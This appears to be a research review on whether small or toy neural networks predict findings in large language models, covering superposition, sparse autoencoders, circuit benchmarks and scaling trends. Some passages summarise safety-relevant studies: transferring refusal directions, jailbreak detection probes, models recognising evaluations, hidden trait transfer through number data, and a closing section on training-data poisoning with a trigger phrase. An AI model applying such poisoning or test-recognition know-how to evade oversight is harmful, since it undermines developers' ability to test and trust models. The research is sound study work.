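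Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the agent's plans from its activations. For each square, the classifiers predicted which direction the agent would later enter from and which way it would push a box off. The plans formed over repeated passes through the network, extending forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers changed the activations to represent another route, the agent often took it. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

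*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green".

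In both networks, activations represented something that would happen several steps later, and changing them changed the steps in between. This functional similarity is very broad and doesn't show that the two networks use the same mechanism. The Sokoban agent builds a route and revises it over many passes, while the language model represents a few possible last words and writes toward one of them.

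It also doesn't show that the Sokoban result predicted the language model result. Lindsey and colleagues had set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes, and were not looking for the agent's mechanism. The Sokoban study makes it more plausible that ordinary training can produce planning, but finding out how a language model plans still requires examining the language model.

### Superposition

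In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed that transformers have little room for passing information between layers, because all the layers read from and add to the same list of numbers for each token. The first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the list has entries. This suggested that networks store many pieces of information in the same numbers, which is called superposition.

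*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a very small autoencoder to study when this happens:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input *x* lists how strongly each feature is present. The matrix *W* compresses it into fewer numbers, and *Wᵀ*, which is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, expands the result back to the original length. The network then adds a constant *b* for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

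The simplest case has two features that are either on (1) or off (0) and one number to store them in. If the first feature has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of −1, and *b* is zero, then the stored number is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

| Features | Stored number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
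| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on. If each is on independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*², so the average error is 2*p*². If the network instead stores only the first feature, with weights of 1 and 0, its error is 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the average error is *p*.

Sharing is better when 2*p*² is less than *p*, or when *p* is below one half. If each feature is on 10% of the time, sharing has an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for storing one. At 1%, the figures are 0.0002 and 0.01. The threshold depends on the setup. A network that stores one feature could use *b* to output *p* for the other, which would cut its error to *p*(1 − *p*) and lower the threshold to one third if the sharing network stayed the same. Sharing would still be better for rare features.

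Without the ReLU, an input of (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), so the network would make an error whenever exactly one feature was on. With more features, the toy model often arranged them in regular shapes, such as five features in two dimensions at the corners of a pentagon.

### Predictions about superposition in real models

The main prediction, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, has held up well. GPT-2 Small represents about 50,000 different tokens using lists of 768 numbers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that early layers represented many features, such as common two-word phrases, through combinations of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders have also extracted far more features from language models than the models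 have dimensions, though the number depends partly on how large researchers make the autoencoder.

Using a related toy model, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that if a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, its loss should be roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, because features overlap less with more dimensions. Four families of open language models fitted this prediction.

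The toy model was a good guide to why networks use superposition, but there is less evidence that its neat shapes recur in large networks. Its features were independent, whereas features in real text often occur together. It also gave each feature a single direction, but some features of language models need more than one. Examples are the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

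### Directions shared by models of different sizes

If two models arrange their features similarly, a direction found in one should have a counterpart in the other. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) learned to map the activations of Gemma-2B to those of Gemma-9B by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. They used this map to transfer steering vectors, directions that change what a model writes, from the smaller model to the larger one. One transferred vector made the larger model write about dogs.

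Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took a direction that makes one model refuse requests and transferred it to another, using 11 models from five families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. With a map learned from ordinary questions, the transferred direction had on average 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised this to 102%. Random directions had almost no effect.

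The difference in model size mattered little. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in the 70-billion-parameter model as that model's own direction. This is strong evidence of configurational correspondence, but only among models that can already answer questions and refuse requests. Armstrong and colleagues cite another study in which transfer got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, though directions transferred well into their own two smallest models. Neither result shows that a direction from a TinyStories model would work in a large one.

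### From language models back to MNIST

Researchers can also find an effect in a large model and use a small one to investigate its cause. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The team prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers in the required format and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

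The proposed explanation is that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. The effect usually disappeared when they came from different base models. If the numbers had instead contained hidden references to owls, both models should have been able to read them.

A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two parameters, both initially 0. Each network's main output is its first parameter, and an extra output is the sum of the two. Training raises the teacher's first parameter to 0.2 and its second to 0.1, so its extra output becomes 0.3. The student is then trained to match only that extra output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's parameters equally, to 0.15. Its main output is therefore 0.15, close to the teacher's 0.2, although the student was never trained on that output.

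Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single small training step. They then tested it with an MNIST classifier that had the usual ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. The teacher learned to recognize digits with the ten ordinary outputs. The student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then identified more than half of the real test digits correctly. A student whose starting parameters differed from the teacher's did not learn to recognize digits.

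The MNIST experiment ruled out any explanation that requires language, since noise images can't contain hidden references to digits as text might to owls. It also let the researchers control the starting parameters exactly, which is difficult with commercial models. The experiment doesn't prove that the same cause is at work in language models, where fine-tuning takes many steps and the proof covers only one. Better evidence is that the language models also depended on a shared starting point. The small network had no preferences to pass on, but it was still useful because the researchers already knew that the effect occurred in large models and needed only to isolate a possible cause.

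## Whether a known right answer makes up for an artificial task

When an interpretability tool explains what happens inside a real model, nobody can mark the explanation right or wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Suppose a tool identifies five attention heads as the ones that add two numbers. Researchers can switch those heads off and see whether the model gets worse at adding, but they have no list of the correct heads to check against.

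In a small setting, the experimenter can plant a known answer and check whether a tool finds it. Such tests have exposed faulty tools and even faulty ways of scoring tools. They are weaker evidence that a tool will work on a real model, and sometimes a tool may fail only because the planted answer is unlike anything a network would learn.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each position independently becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

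One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Given "xacx", the compiled network works as follows:

1. An MLP writes 1 for every "x" and 0 for everything else, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these numbers up to the current position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

The layers of this network share a list of 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold the results of the two steps, so anyone testing a tool knows where to find each result.

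Tracr's networks are unrealistically neat. Each variable has its own place in the list, so nothing is in superposition, and most of the weights and activations are zero. A tool could do well on such a network just by ignoring the zeros.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

To get known answers in more ordinary networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow given circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them. For 85 of the networks, the circuit came from a Tracr program. The last used a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

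The training works by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose an MLP is meant to mark each "x" in the example above. The trainer runs the network on "xacx" but replaces the MLP's output with its output for "aaaa". If the MLP does mark each "x", the answer at the last position should drop from 0.5 to 0, and the trainer penalizes any other answer. The trainer also swaps the activations of parts outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that without this second penalty, the networks did some of the computation outside the circuit.

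The resulting weights look much like those of a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding tools on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. The two tools had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison that relied mainly on circuits people had worked out by hand.

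Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that even the circuits used as the right answer may not be entirely correct. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuits affected the output. This may be a fault of the check, since many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### Casper's two puzzles

For the two puzzles mentioned earlier, Casper planted only the secret rules behind the labels. He trained an MNIST network and a small transformer on those labels and challenged others to work out the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both in 2023. The MNIST network's label depended on whether an image was closer to a particular picture of a 1 or to the negative of that picture. The transformer took two numbers as input, and the solvers traced how it combined them to choose a label.

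Casper could check a proposed rule against his own, but he had no known right answer for the mechanism, because it had developed during training. Neither network followed its rule perfectly, so what each had learned differed at least slightly from Casper's rule. Someone could therefore guess the rule correctly and still be wrong about how the network calculates the label.

### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

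Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough tests of this kind. The MNIST autoencoder squeezes its input into a shorter list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder usually does the opposite, turning a model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry has a direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each entry by its direction and adding up the results. The standard loss is

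loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *x* is the original activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *z* is the long list. The first term is the squared error, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the list. The number λ sets how strongly training favors short explanations. Some newer designs drop the ‖z‖₁ penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

The loss does not require each direction to match one of the model's own features, though researchers hope each one will. Suppose a model has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that nearly always occur together, and its activations are (2, 2) when they do. An autoencoder with the two correct directions stores a 2 for each, so its penalty is 4λ. An autoencoder that merges them into one direction, (0.71, 0.71), stores a single 2.83, so its penalty is 2.83λ. Both rebuild the activations almost perfectly, so the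 autoencoder with the incorrect, merged direction has the lower loss.

### Planted features

Researchers can test how often sparse autoencoders find the right directions by generating activations from features they have chosen, instead of taking activations from a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) both used this method on a fairly large scale.

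| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Numbers in each activation list | 100 | 768 |
| Features active at once, on average | 20 | 34 |
| Relations between features | None | Correlations and hierarchies |
| Entries in the autoencoder | 3,200 | 4,096 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a close relative, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the problem was solvable, so the data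 doesn't explain the other designs' failures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each entry as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which is 1 if the detector catches every occurrence of the feature and raises no false alarms. The best design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. But the classifiers had the advantage of labels, and the autoencoders had room for only a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this limit because real models probably have more features than any autoencoder has entries.

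In both papers, good reconstruction did not reliably show that an autoencoder had found the right features. In SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the activations best but was poor at recovering features.

The two papers report different results for a design called Matryoshka, which makes small groups of entries rebuild the activations by themselves. It was the best at recovering features in SynthSAEBench but one of the three failures in the other test. It kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the hierarchy, so hierarchies may not explain the difference, though they might suit a design whose small groups tend to learn general features. The tests differ in several other ways, so the cause is unclear. A researcher who ran only one of them would get the wrong impression of how firmly a known answer can rank designs.

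### Testing the scores

Planted features can also show whether the scores researchers use on real models are any good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data, built a perfect one directly from the planted features, and then ran versions of three standard tests on all of them.

One test measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association from a classifier, such as one between being a doctor and being a man. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A second test measures whether removing a few entries damages one classifier without harming related ones. Its standard score was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how closely the autoencoder's directions matched the planted ones. The third measures how well a few entries can classify data, and its scores tracked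 true quality fairly well.

Chanin also followed autoencoders during training on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. With some settings, the first two scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. The fault therefore also appeared in a model with no planted answer. Testing scores may be the most convincing use of a known answer, because if a score fails to identify a perfect autoencoder on simple data, we would need a very good reason to trust it on a language model.

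### Sparse autoencoders on real models

Researchers can still check whether a tool is useful when they have no known right answer. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of the earlier prediction about classifiers and unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers on a Gemma model's activations to detect requests for harmful help, then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

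A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one entry from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had hoped that using a few meaningful features would prevent a classifier from relying on accidental patterns. After this and similar results from other groups, it made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

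In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders helped them notice accidental differences in the data, such as prompts of one kind ending in brackets. But they got similar results when they looked for such patterns with simpler methods. They did not rule out that the autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

Korznikov and colleagues found another reason for doubt. They trained autoencoders on two real models, with some parts of the autoencoders fixed at, or kept close to, random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model's answers, compared with 0.72. The remaining parts could still learn, so normal autoencoders may well learn something real, but the usual scores don't show it very clearly.

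Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their classifiers did badly because Gemma had no single feature for harmful intent or because the autoencoder missed it. The synthetic tests remove this uncertainty because their features were known to exist. They don't prove that the autoencoder also missed a feature in Gemma, but they make it harder to attribute the whole failure to the language model.

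### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders split its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

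The two-feature network described earlier stores *x*₁ − *x*₂, so its weights are (1, −1). One way to split them is (1, 0) + (0, −1). When only the first feature is on, deleting the second component leaves the output unchanged. Another way is (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, −0.5). These components also add up to the original weights, but the network needs both for every input, so the first split better meets the second condition.

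Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network in which they thought they knew the right components. In a network that stores 5 features in 2 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 11% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of another function. This happened more often when the network spread the functions over two layers.

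These successes depended on careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) pointed out that the method behind them worked only within a very narrow range of settings, including the number of components that should be active at once. An experimenter who built the answer into a toy network knows roughly what that number should be, but nobody knows it for a real model, so success on the toy network can partly reflect knowledge that won't be available for the real one.

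The first method also needed a lot of computing resources, because each component was as large as the whole network. The new version builds each component from two lists of numbers, so a component of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix takes up 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It estimates which components are necessary for each input, turns down the others by random amounts and trains the components so that the output stays the same. It found the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the first method could barely handle.

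*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) applied a third version to an entire language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, whereas earlier work had covered only one layer of GPT-2 Small. The model is about the size of TinyStories-33M with its embeddings included, but it was trained on the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. The new version searches for the combinations of components that do the most damage when switched off, instead of choosing components at random, and trains the components to withstand their removal.

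Many of the resulting components had a recognizable function, and the researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But they had no known right answer for this model, and in a footnote they question whether true mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys. Resistance to damaging combinations is a demanding substitute test, though the method was also trained for it. The toy networks were useful for finding the first version's faults with few resources, but whether the method finds the right components in a language model is still a matter of judgment.

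### What a pass or a failure is worth

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a "worst-case analysis". If a tool can't find the circuit in a tiny network that does one thing, they argue, it won't give faithful results on leading language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders, which assume that every feature is a single direction. That assumption holds by construction in SynthSAEBench, so a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. ARC made much the same argument about its 432-parameter network.

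A pass is weaker evidence because the test often relies on the same assumptions as the tool. InterpBench mostly assigns each job to a whole attention head or a whole MLP, which suits any tool that looks for whole heads. But the components that Bushnaq and colleagues found in the attention layers of the 67-million-parameter language model typically spanned several heads. A sparse autoencoder could also pass SynthSAEBench and still mishandle the helix that language models use to represent numbers, because a helix isn't a single direction.

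The argument from failure has a weakness too, because it assumes that the planted problem is easier than the real one in every way that matters to the tool, which isn't always true. Two of the tools that did badly on InterpBench, subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because the team had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. Ordinary networks might not have such small gradients, so the two tools may have failed partly because of how the experimenters planted the circuits. This can't be the whole explanation, since a modified version of edge attribution patching also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

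Planted features could also be unrealistically hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues packed 32 features into each dimension and pointed them in random directions. If the features in a real model are arranged more favorably, an autoencoder might do better on that model than on the synthetic data.

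Researchers can reduce this doubt by checking whether a failure on planted answers also appears in ordinary models. SynthSAEBench does fairly well on this check. In real models, as in the benchmark, Matching Pursuit autoencoders rebuild activations well but score badly on other tests, and classifiers trained with labels beat sparse autoencoders. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew about these patterns. It would be better evidence if someone predicted a failure from synthetic data and only then found it in a language model.

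They do report one new failure that could serve as such a prediction. As they made the planted features overlap more, Matching Pursuit autoencoders got better at reconstructing the activations and worse at finding the features. This would be hard to test on a language model, because researchers can't adjust how much its features overlap and don't have a list of the true features.

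## What small models lack, and whether trends across sizes reveal it

A planted answer doesn't help if the small model can't do the task at all. A TinyStories model continues stories but doesn't follow instructions, so researchers can't use one to test whether a training method makes a model better at following instructions. They usually get around this by training models of several sizes and extending the trend to a larger one. This has worked well for quantities that every model has, such as loss, but it works badly for abilities that the small models lack. Sometimes several curves fit the small models equally well but predict different results for the large one.

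### Instructions, reasoning and recognizing a test

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) asked 11 models to label 400 prompts as coming from a test or from real use. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The Qwen and Gemma models, including a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always gave a usable answer, so size was not the only cause.

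A model can also have part of an ability. Manek looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated test prompts from real ones. This signal was strongest in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, yet only 51% of that model's usable answers were correct. Researchers could use such a model to study the internal signal, but not to study how a model behaves once it recognizes a test.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long chains of thought, and did better with shorter, simpler ones. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), however, most of the 16 models tested could follow a chain of 128 if-then steps, although one 8-billion-parameter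 reasoning model got only 70% right. But every step used the same simple rule, and even the "small" models had billions of parameters.

Researchers can sometimes design a task that lets a small model learn a primitive form of the ability. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models of about 1 million parameters on strings of nested brackets. Given `([]{()})`, for example, the model had to output the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair, which are `({(`. Some of the training data also showed the steps, which removed one pair at a time until only the answer was left.

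When training skipped the middle range of nesting depths, the steps raised accuracy at those depths from 80.5% to 98%. Replacing the steps with dots cut it to 4.3%, so their content mattered, not just the extra length. The steps helped less at depths greater than any in training, where accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, and they lowered accuracy at shallower ones. Valle and Reid could complete more than 1,700 training runs in little more than a day on one machine with several graphics cards. Their models are useful for studying when written steps help a network generalize, but they can't show whether a model's written reasoning is honest about its motives, because the steps contain only brackets.

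### An ability that a 1-billion-parameter model lacked

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested whether models can detect a change to their own activations. While a model read five numbered sentences, they added a steering vector for a concept such as "dust" or "betrayal" to its activations on one of them. They then asked it which sentence had the "injected thought". Guessing is right 20% of the time. At the best layer and strength, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about 65% and 88%, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored no better than chance.

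A simpler test, used in earlier work on large Claude models, would have been misleading. It consisted of a yes-or-no question about whether the model detected an injected thought. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the injection made "yes" more likely for any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the effects on the injected-thought question and on unrelated questions had a correlation of 0.999. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had not shown this bias, so the test's validity for large models did not carry over to the smaller one.

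The small model could still learn the task. In a version with ten sentences, fine-tuning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%. Other evidence suggests that training matters as well as size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models with only pretraining can't detect injected vectors, and that the ability appears when developers train a model to prefer one answer over another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the most introspection in the most capable Claude models tested, but some older models did better when trained to avoid refusals. A toy model usually differs from a commercial one in both size and training, so a missing ability may not be due to size.

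### Extending a trend to a larger model

To extrapolate, researchers train the same design at several sizes, measure the same quantity each time and fit a curve. They often choose a power law, in which doubling the size always multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The curve may need a floor, a level the quantity never falls below however large the model gets. Loss has a floor, for example, because no model can predict text perfectly.

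Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training method should stop a model from giving a certain kind of bad answer. The model still gives one on 40% of prompts at 8 million parameters and on 20% at 32 million. Both of these curves fit, where *N* is the number of parameters:

no floor: 0.4 × (N / 8 million)^(−0.5)

floor: 0.05 + 0.35 × (N / 8 million)^(−0.611)

| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 0.05 |
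|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 32 million | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 64 million | 0.141 | 0.148 |
| 250 million | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| 1 billion | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| 5 billion | 0.016 | 0.057 |

At 5 billion parameters, the model with a floor gives more than three times as many bad answers. The floor accounts for an eighth of the bad answers at 8 million parameters and nearly nine-tenths at 5 billion.

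Two sizes aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because any floor from 0 to just under 0.2 gives a curve through both points. Adding a run at 64 million parameters barely helps. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.01, the curves differ there by only 0.007, which is less than one standard deviation. At 250 million, they differ by about two. Averaging roughly ten runs at 64 million would distinguish the curves as well as one run at 250 million, but only if the researchers had tuned every size equally well, since repeating a run doesn't correct a bad setting. A floor would have been just as hard to see in the measurements of SGTM's leakage, which covered 8 to 64 million parameters, whereas the GRAM series reached 5 billion.

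### Training failures that small models reproduced

Teams training large transformers had reported runs that failed at settings that were safe for smaller models. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. In one such failure, the scores that an attention head uses to weigh earlier positions grow until the head attends to only one position. Researchers had fixed this in a 22-billion-parameter image model by rescaling the numbers that produce the scores, and the same fix worked in small language models.

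Every run by Wortsman and colleagues in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to how this score grew with model size and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 and fail at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it did fail, with a largest score close to the forecast.

They used trends to look for less familiar problems too. The Adam rule changes each parameter by roughly this amount:

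update = learning rate × average gradient ÷ (typical gradient size + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. It shrinks the update by only 1% if the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶, but by half if the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁸. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients got smaller as models grew and were approaching 10⁻⁸. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate.

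These are good examples of what small models can reveal, because attention scores and gradients exist in every transformer, including those that train without trouble. Raising the learning rate also let the researchers reproduce a large model's problem in a small one with little compute. But they studied slow failures rather than sudden spikes in the loss, and they knew about the attention problem only because large runs had already failed.

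### Predicting an 8-billion-parameter model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) predicted the loss of Steerling-8B, a language model built so that people can trace its predictions to labeled concepts, by fitting curves to smaller models that covered a thousandfold range of training compute. A curve with a loss floor predicted 2.61 and a curve without one predicted 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72. The curve with a floor predicted well even though the small models left the floor itself very uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 2.5.

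Madsen and colleagues also predicted four measures of interpretability, and three predictions were close. The fourth measure was how much the labeled concepts overlap with unlabeled information, where lower is better. Its actual value was 1.55. A curve based on total compute predicted 2.16, and one with separate terms for model size and amount of text predicted 0.62. The second curve's prediction was further off, even though it had fitted the small models much better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75%. For several measures, Madsen and colleagues write that the small-scale data "does not yet curve enough" to show where improvement will stop.

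The full training run also had problems that tests on 1-billion-parameter models had missed. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, and in the small tests, hiding more of the text as training went on worked slightly better. In the full run, more than half the text was hidden for much of training, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak. The overlap between labeled and unlabeled information also rose sharply in the last third of the run. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model further with a different schedule and compared the predictions with the model after this extra training. The curves predicted that model's loss well, but they did not predict the problems that led to the extra training.

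### A trend that depended on the choice of models

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well activations separated test prompts from real ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The separation improved with model size, roughly following a power law, and the paper proposed using this trend to forecast the behavior of larger models. The main analysis left out Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of unusual results that might have come from test data in their training.

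Manek tested more sizes from the same families and found no such law. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the signal in Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and ended at 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorized the test.

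The earlier work used a newer generation of Gemma, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But a researcher with only the three smallest Qwen models would have forecast a steady rise and been wrong at the next size. The signal was also strongest in the last layers of most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but in much earlier layers in the largest, so someone who used the small models to decide which layer to monitor would have picked a poor one.

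### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, where models perform at chance until they reach a certain size and then improve rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that the examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ganguli and colleagues were concerned that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. If so, tests on small models could look reassuring until just before a dangerous ability appears.

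Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a sum's ten-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A researcher who scored only whole answers would see almost nothing and then a sudden improvement, even if accuracy on single digits rose steadily with size. Hahami and colleagues' results also depend on how they are summarized. At the best setting, accuracy jumps from chance to 65% between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the version with ten sentences, the average over all settings appears to rise gently, from 9.6% to 14.4% and then to 16.8% at 8 billion.

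Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some real discontinuities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two other positions. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a low pretraining loss have it and models with a higher loss don't, whatever their size. Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

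The dispute continues, partly because "emergence" has several meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for any ability a model was not explicitly trained to have, even if the ability grows gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for claims of a sudden jump. The jump should still appear with other scores, parts of the data and prompts, and there should be evidence of a mechanism behind it.

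A practical approach with small models is to measure something that changes before the whole task succeeds, such as the probability of the correct answer. *DataDecide* did this successfully on programming problems. The forecast must still be converted into what users care about, and small errors grow in the conversion. For example, if a researcher predicts 90% accuracy per digit on ten-digit answers and the model reaches 95%, it gets 60% of whole answers right instead of the expected 35%.

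### Poisoned documents across model sizes

A trend can also mislead when researchers express it in the wrong units. An attacker could plant documents in public text that developers collect for training, so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Earlier research measured such an attack as a percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so this implied that attackers would need many more documents to affect them.

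In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents needed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase stayed nearly constant. A forecast from the smallest models that assumed a fixed percentage of poisoned documents would therefore have been more than 20 times too high for the largest.

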